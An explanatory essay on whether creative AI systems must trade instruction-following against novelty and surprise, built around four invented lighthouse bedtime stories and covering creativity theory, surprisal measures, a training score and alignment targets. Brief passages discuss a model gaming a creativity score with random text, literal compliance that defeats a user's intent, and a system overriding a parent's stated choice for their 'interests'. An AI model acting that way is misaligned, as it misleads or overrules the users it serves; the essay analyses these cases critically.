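# Novelty and instruction-following as competing values in creative AI

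## A creative request and the problem it poses

Creative AI systems are programs that produce stories, pictures, music or designs from a user's description. A parent might type, "Write a bedtime story of at most 200 words about a lighthouse keeper, with a happy ending." The request fixes the kind of text, the length, the subject and the ending. It leaves the system latitude to decide who the keeper is, what goes wrong, who tells the story and in what tone. The parent hopes to get the story they asked for, with something in it they would not have thought of themselves.

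Four invented outputs show how those hopes can come apart.

In output A, a storm comes, the keeper climbs the stairs and lights the lamp, a fishing boat finds the harbour, and the crew bring fresh bread in the morning. The story is warm, competent and within the word limit, but the parent could have predicted nearly all of it from the first line.

In Output B, the lighthouse lamp has to go to bed at dawn and does not want to. It asks for one more ship and a glass of water, which the keeper thinks unwise. The keeper finally tells it a story about a very small torch, and both are asleep before the gulls start. Output B is a short bedtime story about a lighthouse keeper and ends happily, as the parent asked, but it casts the lamp as the child, which the parent had never imagined.

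Output C is about a lighthouse keeper who for thirty years has flashed goodnight to a keeper across the strait whom she has never met. One night no light answers. She flashes goodnight anyway, and keeps doing so every night, though nobody is there. It is the most original and moving of the four outputs, but it does not have a happy ending.

Output D is a string of 150 words drawn at random from a dictionary, beginning "gravel nineteen upholster whom". It meets the word limit but none of the request's other requirements.

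The parent wants to be surprised and also wants what they asked for. Output A satisfies the request but isn't surprising. Output C is surprising, but it is a departure because it replaces something the request states. Output B does both by using its latitude in a way the parent did not foresee. The parent cannot guarantee a story like B by writing a more detailed request, because asking for the sulking lamp and the glass of water would remove the surprise. A developer could adjust the system to produce fewer stories like A, but the stories that replaced them might resemble C and D rather than B.

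People have discussed obedience and surprise together for as long as they have discussed creative machines. *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2023) begins its history of the subject in 1843, with Ada Lovelace's remarks on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. Lovelace wrote that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In 1950 Alan Turing restated this objection as the claim that a machine can never "take us by surprise". The parent wants a machine that follows the request and also surprises them.

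### What makes a story creative

Probably nobody had written the exact words of output D before, so newness alone cannot be what people admire in a creative story. Immanuel Kant made this point in 1790 when he observed that there can be "original nonsense". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), many readers see that remark as an early form of the definition of creativity that most psychologists now use, though some scholars dispute this reading.

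Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger gave that definition its usual wording in a 2012 article, "The Standard Definition of Creativity", which says that creativity requires both originality and effectiveness. Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Creativity in AI*, mention a catalogue of more than a hundred proposed definitions, but Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, judged some version of the two-part formula to be by far the most common. A large amount of one part does not make up for a lack of the other. Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, illustrate this with an aeroplane made of cinderblocks, which is highly original but useless, and a reinvented wheel, which is useful but not original at all. Output D is like the aeroplane, while Output A is useful but not very original.

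Output C is harder to place because the word "effective" is ambiguous. Psychologists have used many terms for this second part of the definition, including "useful", "worthwhile", "fit" and "appropriate to the task at hand". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains effectiveness as being task-appropriate or valued. People usually value a solution that suits the task, so the "or" often makes no difference. It matters for the lighthouse story because a reader may value C above the other three outputs even though C is not appropriate to the task the parent set. The standard definition therefore does not settle whether C is a creative success or a failed attempt.

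The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden added a third condition. In her definition, which Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, applies to everything from scientific theories to penny-whistles, being creative means being able to produce thoughts or objects that are "new, surprising, and valuable". Ismayilzada and colleagues point out that this comes close to the test that the United States Patent Office applies to inventions, which must be new, useful and non-obvious. Output A shows what the extra condition is for. Its exact wording may well be new, and it is a perfectly useful bedtime story, so on a lenient reading it passes the two-part test. It fails Boden's, because nothing in it goes against what the parent expected. (How to measure surprise is a separate matter, and researchers have proposed several ways.)

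Some theorists also want conditions that concern the maker. Several philosophers hold that only an agent can create, so a beautiful and unique snowflake is not creative. Runco has proposed that evaluators also consider intentionality and authenticity. Kim and Runco conclude that a story produced entirely by a machine scores zero on that condition, and therefore zero overall, however good it is, and deserves only the name "artificial creativity". Boden lists similar objections (the machine is not conscious, it has no desires or values) but accepts them for the sake of discussion and asks whether a computer can produce ideas that at least *appear* creative. The parent's difficulty is the same whichever side wins that dispute, because it depends on whether the story surprises them and whether it ends happily.

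### New to whom, and surprising in what way

Suppose a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* remarks that sleep heals people the way knitting mends an unravelled sleeve. Boden thinks it would be odd to deny her credit because Shakespeare had the idea first, and she explains why by distinguishing two kinds of creativity. An idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it. It is historically creative, or H-creative, if so far as anyone knows no one has had it before. An idea that is new in history is also new to the person who has it, so H-creativity is a special case of P-creativity. Historians of art and science care mostly about H-creativity, but Boden cares more about P-creativity because she is interested in how minds produce ideas.

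The distinction needs some adjustment for AI, because it is not obvious what "new to its maker" means when the maker is a program. Franceschelli and Musolesi count a text as new in this sense if it does not occur in the program's training data. They also add B-novelty, or novelty to the beholder, which something can have even if it is old to its maker and to the world. If a picture book from the 1970s also features a lighthouse lamp that will not go to bed, then output B is not historically new, and if the book was in the training data, B is not new to the program either. A parent who has never seen the book will be just as delighted, but a publisher about to print the story would have reason to worry. Saying that the user wants something new is therefore incomplete without specifying to whom it should be new.

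Surprise comes in three sorts according to Boden, and each goes with a different way of being creative.

Something can surprise us because it is improbable, as when a 100-to-1 outsider wins the Derby. Combinational creativity produces this kind of surprise by putting familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. Boden's examples include a physicist who compares the atom to the solar system and the cartoonists who drew Ken Livingstone, then Mayor of London and a well-known keeper of newts, with a newt's crest and tail. The combination has to make sense, which for Boden means that an intelligible path must lead from one idea to the other. Shaking marbles in a bag also produces new combinations, but no such path connects them, and the same is true of output D. Output B combines a lighthouse lamp with a child stalling at bedtime, and the path between them is easy to see once pointed out, because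 both are supposed to go out at a fixed hour.

The other two sorts of creativity depend on what Boden calls a conceptual space, a style of thinking that a group of people share, with its own elements and rules for combining them. Limericks, chess and tonal music are examples. In exploratory creativity, someone finds a possibility that the rules already allowed but nobody had noticed. Boden compares this to a driver who leaves the motorway and discovers a small road that was on the map all along. The idea is surprising because people hadn't realised that a familiar style allowed it. Output B is exploratory as well as combinational because it does something new within the customs of the bedtime story, such as small troubles and a sleepy close.

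In transformational creativity, the maker drops or alters a rule of the style. This allows ideas that were impossible under the old rule, so people feel that nobody could have thought of the result. Arnold Schoenberg arrived at atonal music by giving up the rule that a piece must begin and end in the same key, and Lobachevsky and others arrived at new geometries by giving up one of Euclid's axioms. Boden regards such cases as the deepest kind of creativity.

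Output C does not belong in this category, although it also breaks a rule. Schoenberg broke a rule of a musical tradition, whereas C breaks a rule set by one parent's request. As a piece of storytelling, C is quite orthodox; Hans Christian Andersen wrote many sad stories for children. An output can therefore violate a user's instructions without transforming anything, which matters to any argument that creativity requires disobedience.

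Boden distinguishes two meanings of "new" and three of "surprising", but says nobody could count the meanings of "valuable". Tastes vary between cultures and between groups within a culture, they change, and they are hard to put into words. Some of the creative programs she described in 2004 made coloured images by altering their own rules at random, generation after generation. Producing the changes was easy, but the programmers could not state their aesthetic values clearly enough for the program to pick the best image in each generation, so a person, often a gallery visitor, picked it. Developers of modern systems address the same problem by collecting human judgements in advance and training the program on them.

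### How a language model handles a request

Today, the system that receives the lighthouse request would be built around a large language model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines this as an AI model trained on large amounts of text to perform tasks such as generating, translating or summarising language. The parent's request is a prompt, the input a user gives the model.

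*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) briefly describes what happens next. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token tᵢ given all the tokens before it. After "the keeper climbed the", for example, "stairs" might be very probable, "ladder" less so and "mast" even less. The system draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the story is finished. Because each token is drawn at random, the same request can produce different stories.

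The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pre-training, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it predicts the text better. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but hasn't been specifically trained to do what people ask. Franceschelli and Musolesi give the example of the prompt "I wrote a new poem this morning:". The model continues with whatever is most likely to follow, which is something close to what others have written before. Given the lighthouse request, a base model might write a story, or it might write a second writing exercise if similar lines in its training data usually appeared in lists.

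Post-training turns the base model into one that answers prompts. The relevant part of it, called instruction training here, usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to sample prompts and developers train the model to produce similar ones. Developers then train the model on people's preferences, most famously through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare and rank several outputs for the same prompt, and developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. Some developers instead use direct preference optimisation, a more efficient method that learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model.

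The two demands on a creative system first have to be weighed against each other when someone ranks its outputs. A person comparing outputs A, B and C may easily put B first. To order the other two, they must decide how much a broken instruction should count against a better story, and the model will be trained on that decision and many others like it. For mathematics and computer code, developers can often avoid relying on such judgements because a program can check whether an answer is correct. A program can also check that a story has no more than 200 words, but readers still have to judge whether the part with the glass of water is funny.

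Developers call a model aligned once post-training has made its outputs "helpful, honest and harmless." The word also has a broader use. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment, its opposite, as an AI's tendency to use its abilities against human intentions, values or norms. Those humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. In the lighthouse case, the relevant human is primarily the user. Output C conflicts with the wording of the parent's request. Whether it also conflicts with the parent's intention depends on why they asked for a happy ending, which is not stated in the request. The child may lie awake after sad stories, or the parent may have added the phrase out of habit.

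## Novelty, surprise and value

The three terms in Boden's definition, novelty, surprise and value, are all relative. Output B, the story of the lamp that will not go to bed, can be new to one reader and old to another. Novelty is how far an output differs from a stated set of earlier outputs, such as one family's books, a model's training data or everything ever published. Surprise is how far an output differs from what a particular person expected or a model predicted. Value is how good an output is to a stated judge or for a stated purpose. The sad story, output C, might have great value to the editor of a literary magazine but very little to a parent at bedtime.

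In *Novelty or Surprise?*, Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) reviewed formal definitions of both concepts and complained that many researchers use the words more or less interchangeably. On their account, recognising that something is new requires comparing it with what is in memory, while being surprised by it requires already having a prediction that it contradicts.

Novelty and surprise can easily occur separately. Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, give the example of someone who comes home to find the fridge missing because a housemate has sent it for repair. This is surprising unless the housemate mentioned the repair beforehand, in which case the kitchen looks as it never has before, but exactly as expected. Similarly, a parent who has already read fifty stories like output A will find the fifty-first new but expected.

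Something can also be surprising but old. In *Interrupting the Loop*, Ono Filho (2026) let base models write long texts with no task and interrupted them every few hundred tokens with a sentence that changed the subject, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name,". The interruptions rotated through four such sentences, and when one recurred, the model often copied what it had written earlier. When interruptions came every 150 to 300 tokens, 65 to 80 per cent of the passages that followed them were mostly word-for-word repeats. A second language model, used as a judge, gave these repeats credit for surprise and even more for connecting distant ideas. The judge saw only 600 tokens at a time, and much of the earlier text they copied was further back than that.

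### Putting numbers on novelty and surprise

The most direct measure of novelty is distance from the reference set. Suppose we describe each bedtime story by whether it has a storm, a rescue, a talking object, a refusal to sleep and a happy ending, and the parent's shelf holds three books. All three end happily. The first also has a storm and a rescue, the second has a talking tugboat that rescues somebody, and the third has a child who refuses to sleep. The distance between two stories is the number of features on which they differ, and a story's novelty is its distance from the nearest book on the shelf.

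Output A matches the storm book on every feature, so its novelty is 0. Output B differs from the book about the sleepless child only in having a talking object, so it gets 1. Output C has none of the five features and gets 2. If the parent buys a picture book about a lamp that refuses to sleep, B's novelty drops to 0 even though its text hasn't changed.

Output D, the random words, has none of the five features either, so it also gets 2. This shows two weaknesses in the method. First, the score depends on which features we chose, and these five do not distinguish a moving story from a list of words. Second, distance tends to give meaningless output a high score. Grace and Maher report this criticism in *Specific curiosity as a cause and consequence of transformational creativity*, attributing it to researchers who prefer to measure novelty by how much an artefact helps an observer understand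 the world. Better features would solve the first problem but might make the second worse, because good enough features would show that D is unlike any story ever written.

Surprise is measured from a probability rather than a distance. The surprisal of an event is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the observer gave it beforehand. A certain event has a surprisal of 0 bits, and a one-in-1,024 event has 10. Surprisals add up along a sequence, which makes them convenient for text. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the phrase has a probability of 1/64 and a surprisal of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. The measure is very common in research on speech, music and language, according to *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences*.

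The same output can surprise a user and be routine for the model, and surprisal measures the difference. Suppose a model puts a talking object in a quarter of its bedtime stories, while a parent would have guessed one story in 500. A talking object then carries 2 bits of surprisal for the model and about 9 for the parent.

Surprisal doesn't always match what people find surprising, though. Barto and colleagues discuss an example from the theorist Günther Palm, in which a lottery draws the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. The draw would astonish people, although it is just as probable as 5, 11, 19, 26, 34, 41. Palm explains that we react to the description and not to the exact numbers. Very few draws fit a description as simple as "the first six numbers", while a great many fit "a jumble". The same is true of stories. Any particular wording of a bedtime story is extremely improbable, including output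 A's. The parent is surprised that the lamp behaves like a child, and a list of token probabilities doesn't include that description.

Another difficulty is that surprisal measures only how predictable something is, as *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* points out, and not whether it is useful or relevant. Each frame of television static is one of an enormous number of equally likely patterns, so its surprisal is very high, yet nobody watches static for long. Output D is the verbal equivalent. To a reader who knows that each word is drawn at random from a dictionary of 50,000, every word carries about 15.6 bits and the whole output more than 2,300.

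Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi proposed Bayesian surprise to deal with the static. It measures how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. If P(M) is the probability of a hypothesis M before the observation D, and P(M|D) is its probability afterwards, Bayesian surprise is the sum over all hypotheses of P(M|D) log₂ [P(M|D)/P(M)]. This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and Itti and Baldi call its unit a "wow".

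Suppose the parent thinks there is a 3/4 chance that the system is a hack, which would write something as playful as output B only 5 per cent of the time, and a 1/4 chance that it is a wit, which would do so 45 per cent of the time. After the parent reads B, Bayes' theorem reverses these odds, giving a 1/4 chance of a hack and a 3/4 chance of a wit. The Bayesian surprise is ¼ log₂ (1/3) + ¾ log₂ 3, or about 0.79 wows. If the system writes stories of the same kind on the next two nights, the Bayesian surprise falls to 0.25 wows and then to 0.03. Over the same three nights, surprisal falls from 2.7 bits to 1.5 to 1.2, and it then settles just above 1 because even a wit writes such a story only 45 per cent of the time. Bayesian surprise approaches zero as the parent becomes sure what kind of system it is, much as it does for a viewer who has grown used to static.

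But nonsense can still score highly on Bayesian surprise the first time it appears. If the parent thought there was a 1 per cent chance that the system was broken, and output D makes them certain that it is, the Bayesian surprise is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 wows, more than eight times the score for B. A second output like D would then score zero. Bayesian surprise therefore explains why nonsense becomes boring, but somebody still has to judge whether the first piece was any good.

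### What novelty and surprise have in common

Grace and Maher describe novelty, surprise and Boden's transformational creativity as "three long-lost cousins" and trace all of them to unexpectedness, the degree to which an artefact violates an observer's confident predictions. In their account, novelty is unexpectedness relative to the prediction that a field will continue as it has so far. Surprise is the feeling that unexpectedness produces. Transformational creativity is surprise measured by how much the artefact changes what people know about the field, which makes it similar to Bayesian surprise.

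The word "confident" matters because somebody who knows nothing about Norwegian cookery has no firm expectations about it. An unfamiliar Norwegian dish reveals their ignorance without violating any prediction. Grace and Maher therefore want a creative system to track how confident it is in each prediction, as well as the prediction itself.

Their account handles the missing fridge quite well. The kitchen violates the prediction that things will stay as they were, but not the one that the housemate's warning produced. The account thus treats two seemingly separate ideas as two sources of prediction. But after the warning nobody makes the first prediction any more, and the kitchen is new only by comparison with it. It seems simpler to say that the kitchen differs from earlier kitchens, which is the distance measure again. Grace and Maher say any of the three cousins can indicate creativity,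 but only together with value, which is not one of them.

### A score for originality and value

A developer who wants to train a model towards creative output needs a number to train it on. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, propose one that a language model can compute without human judges. For a request x and an output y, the score is

s(x, y) = λᵥ log p(x|y) − λₒ log p(y|x).

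The second term is surprisal, which Franceschelli and Musolesi call originality. The less likely the output is given the request, the higher the score. The first term, which they call value, measures how easily someone could guess the request from the output. If a reader of output B can tell that the request was for a short, happy bedtime story about a lighthouse keeper, then B must be a decent example of one. The weights λᵥ and λₒ determine how much each term counts.

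In practice, they average both terms over the number of tokens so that length does not determine the result, and adjust for the probability of the model's most likely token at each point. To estimate p(x|y), they add a question such as "How would you describe this text?" after the output and measure how probable the original request is as the answer.

The table applies the averaged score to the four lighthouse outputs, without the adjustment for the favourite token. The probabilities are invented, and the logarithms are base 2. For output B, for example, a typical request token has probability 1/2 given the story, which contributes −1, and a typical story token has probability 1/8 given the request, which contributes +3.

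| Output | Request token, given output | Output token, given request | Score with equal weights | Score with value weighted 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (predictable) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | −3 |
| B (sulking lamp) | 1/2 | 1/8 | 2 | −1 |
| C (sad ending) | 1/4 | 1/16 | 2 | −4 |
| D (random words) | 1/64 | 1/4,096 | 6 | −12 |

With equal weights, the random words easily score highest. With value weighted four to one, B comes first and D last. At three to one, A and C tie, and at lower ratios C beats A. Choosing the weight therefore means deciding how much a broken instruction should count against a more original story, which a person must also decide when ranking outputs for a reward model.

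Random words win partly because of the formula itself, not only because of the numbers chosen. Before any averaging, Bayes' theorem makes log p(x|y) − log p(y|x) equal to log p(x) − log p(y). Since the request x is fixed, equal weights give the highest score to whichever text y is least probable in general, whatever the user asked for. Averaging over tokens breaks this identity, but the table shows that random words can still win. The risk is lower in training because the model generates the outputs itself and at first rarely produces anything like D.

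Franceschelli and Musolesi trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to write poems in a given style and tone, using several versions of the score. When they weighted the score's two terms equally, without rescaling them, none of the poems contained garbled text, but on styles and tones outside the training set, the longest passage that matched an existing poem grew from 8 tokens to 41. When they rescaled the terms to vary by similar amounts, which gave originality more influence, copying stayed low, but the share of poems without garbled text on those requests fell from 100 per cent to 60 in one version and 40 in another. None of the trained models scored much differently from the original, perhaps because the two terms oppose each other, as a 2019 limit theorem by Lav Varshney on Bayesian surprise and quality would suggest. On mathematics problems, the same method raised accuracy by at most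 about one percentage point on one test and half a point on the other.

The first term also measures less than its name, "value", suggests. The request can be inferred just as easily from a dull story about a happy lighthouse keeper as from a delightful one, which is why A and B have the same figure in the table. An output that only restated the request would score higher on this term than either. Franceschelli and Musolesi acknowledge that a model might find ways to raise the score without becoming more valuable or original. The term is closer to a measure of instruction-following, and the score is more useful when we read it that way. It weighs what the user asked for against what the model would normally have written, and somebody else has to judge whether the result is good.

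### Whether surprise is a separate requirement

The score has no separate term for novelty, because Franceschelli and Musolesi think that novelty and surprise become the same thing within a single context. A trained model is roughly a compressed record of its training data. If it assigns an output low probability for a given request, the output is both unexpected and unlike the training data for that context. This is reasonable if the score only measures novelty and surprise relative to the model, but it doesn't show whether the output is new or surprising to the parent, who has read different books and expects different things.

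*The Dynamic Creativity of Proto-artifacts in Generative Computational Co-creation*, by Salamanca, Gómez-Marín and Jordà, reports a 2023 experiment in which 43 people with varying amounts of musical training played the part of a producer working on an album. They heard 20 one-minute fragments of unfinished ambient music, without knowing that a program had composed them, and rated each from one to six for surprise, value and novelty. Two fragments were repeats to check consistency, and the researchers discarded the answers of three highly trained listeners who gave the same fragment very different ratings when it was repeated.

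The average rating was 3.72 for novelty, 3.86 for surprise and 4.12 for value. Value scored significantly higher than the other two, but novelty and surprise did not differ significantly (p = 0.119). Salamanca and colleagues cautiously concluded that novelty and value are enough for judging unfinished work, without Boden's third condition, surprise.

Similar average ratings do not show that people treat novelty and surprise as one thing. Suppose listeners had given half the fragments a 6 for novelty and a 1 for surprise, and the other half the reverse. Both averages would be 3.5, even though every fragment had received opposite ratings for the two qualities. We would need to know whether the fragments that scored high on one also scored high on the other. By the same reasoning, value and surprise would also be one thing for listeners with low or medium training, whose average ratings for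 those two did not differ significantly either. The researchers also did not ask how creative each fragment was, so we cannot tell from the ratings which qualities a judgement of creativity needs. Salamanca and colleagues acknowledge that the unfinished state of the music may have blurred the distinction between novelty and surprise.

Xu and colleagues designed an experiment to separate novelty from surprise. Twelve people searched for a goal image among eleven images, moving from one to the next by clicking one of four grey disks under each. They had no indication of whether they were getting closer. Random clicking would have taken about 10,000 actions to reach the goal, but the participants needed 118 on average the first time and fewer than 20 once they had learnt the way. After they had reached the goal five times, the researchers swapped two of the images without telling them. Everyone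 had seen both images many times, so they were hardly novel, but they now appeared in unexpected places.

Xu and colleagues calculated novelty from how rarely an image had appeared. If a participant has seen 89 images, one that came up 24 times has a smoothed frequency of (24 + 1)/(89 + 11), or 1/4, which gives 2 bits of novelty, while one that never came up has a frequency of 1/100 and about 6.6 bits. They calculated surprise from how improbable an image was given the previous image and the disk that the participant had clicked. Novelty best explained where people explored before they had found the goal, and surprise best explained how quickly they relearnt the route after the swap. The two also had distinguishable effects in recordings of the participants' brain activity. Twelve people is a small sample, and clicking on disks is very different from reading stories, but the experiment shows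 that novelty and surprise can affect the same person differently, which the music study was not designed to detect.

A developer can measure novelty against a library without knowing anything about the user, but measuring surprise requires some idea of what that user expects, which changes with every story they read. If a parent has already read four stories about an object that refuses to go to bed, a fifth may have a different object and setting, and so be fairly novel by most distance measures, but the parent will expect the refusal.

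### Whether something worthless can be creative

Nearly everyone agrees that creativity requires some kind of novelty, but whether it also requires value is more controversial. Dorin and Korb (2009), in *Improbable Creativity*, leave value out and define creativity by probabilities. They call any procedure that generates things partly by chance a framework, so Minimalism and biological evolution are both frameworks. In their view, being creative means introducing and using a framework that is fairly likely to produce things that existing frameworks would rarely produce. Suppose the usual way of writing bedtime stories produces a sulking lamp in one story out of 10,000, and a writer adopts the rule "let the furniture be the child", which produces something similar in one out of five. The new rule makes such stories 2,000 times as likely, and it is creative to that degree whether or not anybody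 likes them.

Dorin and Korb's main argument is that whatever makes an activity creative must belong to the activity itself, whereas value depends on how people later receive the results. Van Gogh and Copernicus became widely appreciated only after their deaths, and for centuries critics undervalued the work of women in art and science. It would be perverse to conclude that these people were less creative until opinion changed.

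Dorin and Korb reject appropriateness for a similar reason. The researcher Graeme Ritchie had argued that a creative visual artist's work must meet the constraints that distinguish visual art from everything else. They reply that breaking those constraints casts doubt on whether the work is visual art, not on whether it is creative. They add that Boden is in a weak position to insist on appropriateness, because her own concept of transformational creativity involves dropping the rules of a style.

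The standard objection is Kant's "original nonsense". If novelty is enough, output D seems to qualify. Dorin and Korb answer with the example of Racter, an early program that filled templates with randomly chosen words and produced lines such as "Can I skip to my attorney?" Readers found it startling at first but soon became bored. Dorin and Korb attribute the boredom to the novelty running out, since after a few sentences readers expect more incoherence. This explains the boredom well and agrees with the way Bayesian surprise falls to zero after one output like D. It is a weaker reason to exclude the first piece of nonsense, because a random-word generator, when it was new, was likely to produce things that earlier frameworks had rarely produced.

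Hills and Bird (2018), in *Creativity Without Value*, have a better answer. Original nonsense shows that originality is not sufficient for creativity, but it does not show that the missing ingredient is value. They suggest it is imagination. Nonsense with no content cannot have come from the imagination, because to imagine is always to imagine something, while nonsense with some content may well be creative to a very small degree. They also doubt that Kant used the argument that others attribute to him. A few pages after the famous remark, Kant describes taste as "clipping its wings", meaning the wings of genius, which would be odd if genius produced only good work.

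Their positive argument relies on examples of creative failure. Gottlob Frege's attempt to derive mathematics from logic contained a contradiction, but it would have been just as creative if nobody had learnt anything from it. The astronomer William Herschel discovered Uranus and believed that the Sun had a cool, inhabited surface. Anyone who holds that creativity requires value must either attribute these two ideas to different abilities or say that only one was creative, even though both came from the same imagination.

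In defence of the view that creativity requires value, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares creativity with progress, which is change that we praise and so has to be change for the better. Berys Gaut and Paisley Livingston weaken the requirement to accommodate ingenious crimes. Gaut asks only that a creative thing be good of its kind, as a method of torture might be, and Livingston asks only that it be effective for its intended purpose. Hills and Bird respond with the example of a torturer who invents an elaborate device that kills its victims too quickly. The device is bad even as a method of torture, but devising it may have taken a good deal of creativity.

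The examples seem to show that we call people creative even when their ideas fail. They are less useful for assessing a program, because imagination is a feature of the process that produced a story, and a reader usually has only the story. If Dorin and Korb are right, a clumsy version of the sulking lamp could be as creative as output B, but the parent would still want the combination they call "valued creativity".

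Separating the terms makes output C easier to describe than it was under the standard definition. C has value for many readers but doesn't suit the parent's request. Under Dorin and Korb's definition, neither fact affects how creative it is.

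## What it means to follow a creative request

Output C is the most moving of the four lighthouse stories, and it ignores what the parent said about the ending. It is tempting to think that these facts are connected, and that a system has to disobey people in order to be creative. The argument for this view has four steps:

1. Creative output must surprise the user.
2. What surprises the user is not what they asked for.
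3. An aligned system gives users what they asked for.
4. Therefore, no aligned system is creative.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

Step 1 is open to doubt. The standard two-part definition of creativity doesn't mention surprise, and a creative work can surprise everyone except the person who requested it. A novelist who thinks of the sulking lamp herself and asks a system to write it up will not be surprised by the lamp, though her readers may be. But rejecting step 1 doesn't help the parent, who wants to be surprised whether or not creativity requires it. Steps 2 and 3 alone imply that an aligned system can never surprise the parent.

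### Two meanings of "what they asked for"

A customer asks a florist for twenty pounds' worth of yellow flowers and goes home with freesias. The florist has done exactly what the customer asked, even though the customer never mentioned freesias and may not know what they are.

The four-step argument depends on the same ambiguity. Step 2 is plausible if "what they asked for" means the particular thing the user had in mind, while step 3 is plausible if it means anything that satisfies the request. If the phrase has the second meaning throughout, as it does for the florist, step 2 is false because output B satisfies the whole request and the parent did not expect it. If it has the first meaning, step 3 fails because the parent had no complete story in mind for the system to reproduce.

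Some users have already imagined the picture they want. An art director may know exactly where the gulls should be, and any surprise in the picture will be a fault. The argument works for her, but she loses nothing by it, since she did not want to be surprised.

We can put a rough figure on how much surprise a request allows. Suppose the parent can distinguish N kinds of story that would satisfy the request. The probabilities they give to these kinds cannot add up to more than 1, so at least one kind must have a probability of 1/N or less, and its surprisal is at least log₂ N bits. If there are 1,000 kinds of short, happy story about a lighthouse keeper, at least one of them carries about 10 bits. If the parent also specifies the sulking lamp, the glass of water and the small torch, perhaps four kinds remain, and the guarantee falls to 2 bits. When only one output satisfies the request and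 the user is sure the system will produce it, no surprise is left. (The calculation doesn't show that the surprising stories are any good. Most of the thousand may be dreadful.)

A user can also be surprised that the system managed the task at all. A mathematician who asks for a proof of a conjecture has stated exactly what would count as success. If she thinks the system has a 1 per cent chance of finding a proof, a correct one carries about 6.6 bits of surprisal, even though it is what she asked for.

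Step 2 is therefore false as a general rule, although it comes close to being true of very specific requests. Systems that surprise people more may still tend to break more instructions in practice, but only experiments can show whether they do.

### Six things a system could be aligned with

In Step 3, alignment means giving people what they asked for. Philosophical work on alignment distinguishes six possible targets, and only the first fits that description well. The table applies all six to output C.

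| Target | What the system provides | Would it provide output C? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the parent's words require | No, because the ending is sad |
| Intentions | What the parent meant by those words | No, if the happy ending was there to help the child sleep; perhaps, if the parent added it out of habit |
| Revealed preferences | What the parent's behaviour suggests they prefer | Yes, if they keep going back to sad stories |
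| Ideal preferences | What the parent would want if informed and rational | Yes, if they would choose C after considering both kinds of story |
| Interests | What is objectively good for the parent | Only if C would do them more good than a happy story |
| Values | What the system morally ought to do | Only if C is compatible with what it owes to both parent and child |

A system that follows only the literal instructions can't return C, but it could return something worse by adding the sentence "And everyone was happy" to the end of C. That would match the wording of the parent's request without giving the parent the story they wanted. AI researchers broadly agree that systems should not be this literal. Aligning the system with the parent's intention rules this out, because a parent who asks for a happy ending doesn't mean a sad ending with a cheerful sentence added.

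Revealed preferences are a poor guide to anything new. A parent who has only received stories like A has had no chance to choose or reject one like B, so their past choices contain little evidence about it. They may also have stopped hoping for anything better, since people's preferences adapt to what they usually get. The same behaviour can also have several explanations. For example, a parent who often rereads sad stories may be reading them alone after the child has gone to sleep, rather than choosing them for the child.

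Ideal preferences seem better suited to creative work, because people often cannot say what they would like until they have seen it. But a parent who knew everything about output B would already know about the lamp, so the story could no longer surprise them. The preference that matters is therefore the one an informed parent would have on behalf of their uninformed self, much as someone who has finished a detective novel may want a friend to read it without knowing who did it.

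A system that served the parent's interests might overrule the parent altogether. It would have a reason to write C for a parent who had firmly refused it if sad stories did the parent good, or to write nothing if an early night did them more good. Moral values can limit this, because they include the parent's right to decide what is read at bedtime. They also include concern for the child, who is not the user but has to fall asleep after hearing the story.

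So step 3 is true of only one target, and not a very attractive one. But the targets that can favour C depend on facts the system may not have, such as why the parent wanted a happy ending or who reads the sad stories, so this doesn't show that creative systems should disobey more often. A later section covers formal models of obedience, which deal with this uncertainty. Under any of the six targets, originality counts in C's favour only to the extent that the parent wants it, benefits from it or has some moral reason to welcome it.

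### Adding, replacing and contradicting

People speak of a system "going beyond" a request, but there are several ways to do this, and they cause different amounts of trouble.

Output B uses the latitude in the parent's request. The parent left open what would go wrong in the story, and the system decided that the lamp would refuse to go to bed. The story still follows everything the parent asked for.

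A system asked for a story of at most 200 words could add a lullaby after it. This need not break any stated part of the request if the story and lullaby together stay within the limit. But people who ask for something usually also want the system not to add a lot of other things, though how much they mind varies. Someone collecting ideas for a children's book may be glad of five extra stories, but a printer who has ordered text for one page will not be. Additions are at least easy to notice and delete.

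Output C is still a short story about a lighthouse keeper, but it replaces the kind of ending the parent specified with a different one. A replacement can be harder to notice than an addition because nothing looks out of place. A parent who reads C aloud without checking it first will discover the problem in the last few lines, at the same time as the child.

An output contradicts a request when it works against the request's purpose. A story that urged children to stay up until morning would contradict the parent's request even if it had the right length, subject and ending. Output C also contradicts the request if the happy ending was meant to help the child sleep.

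An output that departs further from the request isn't necessarily more surprising. The lamp in B may surprise the parent more than the sad ending in C, which many readers will expect from the moment no light answers.

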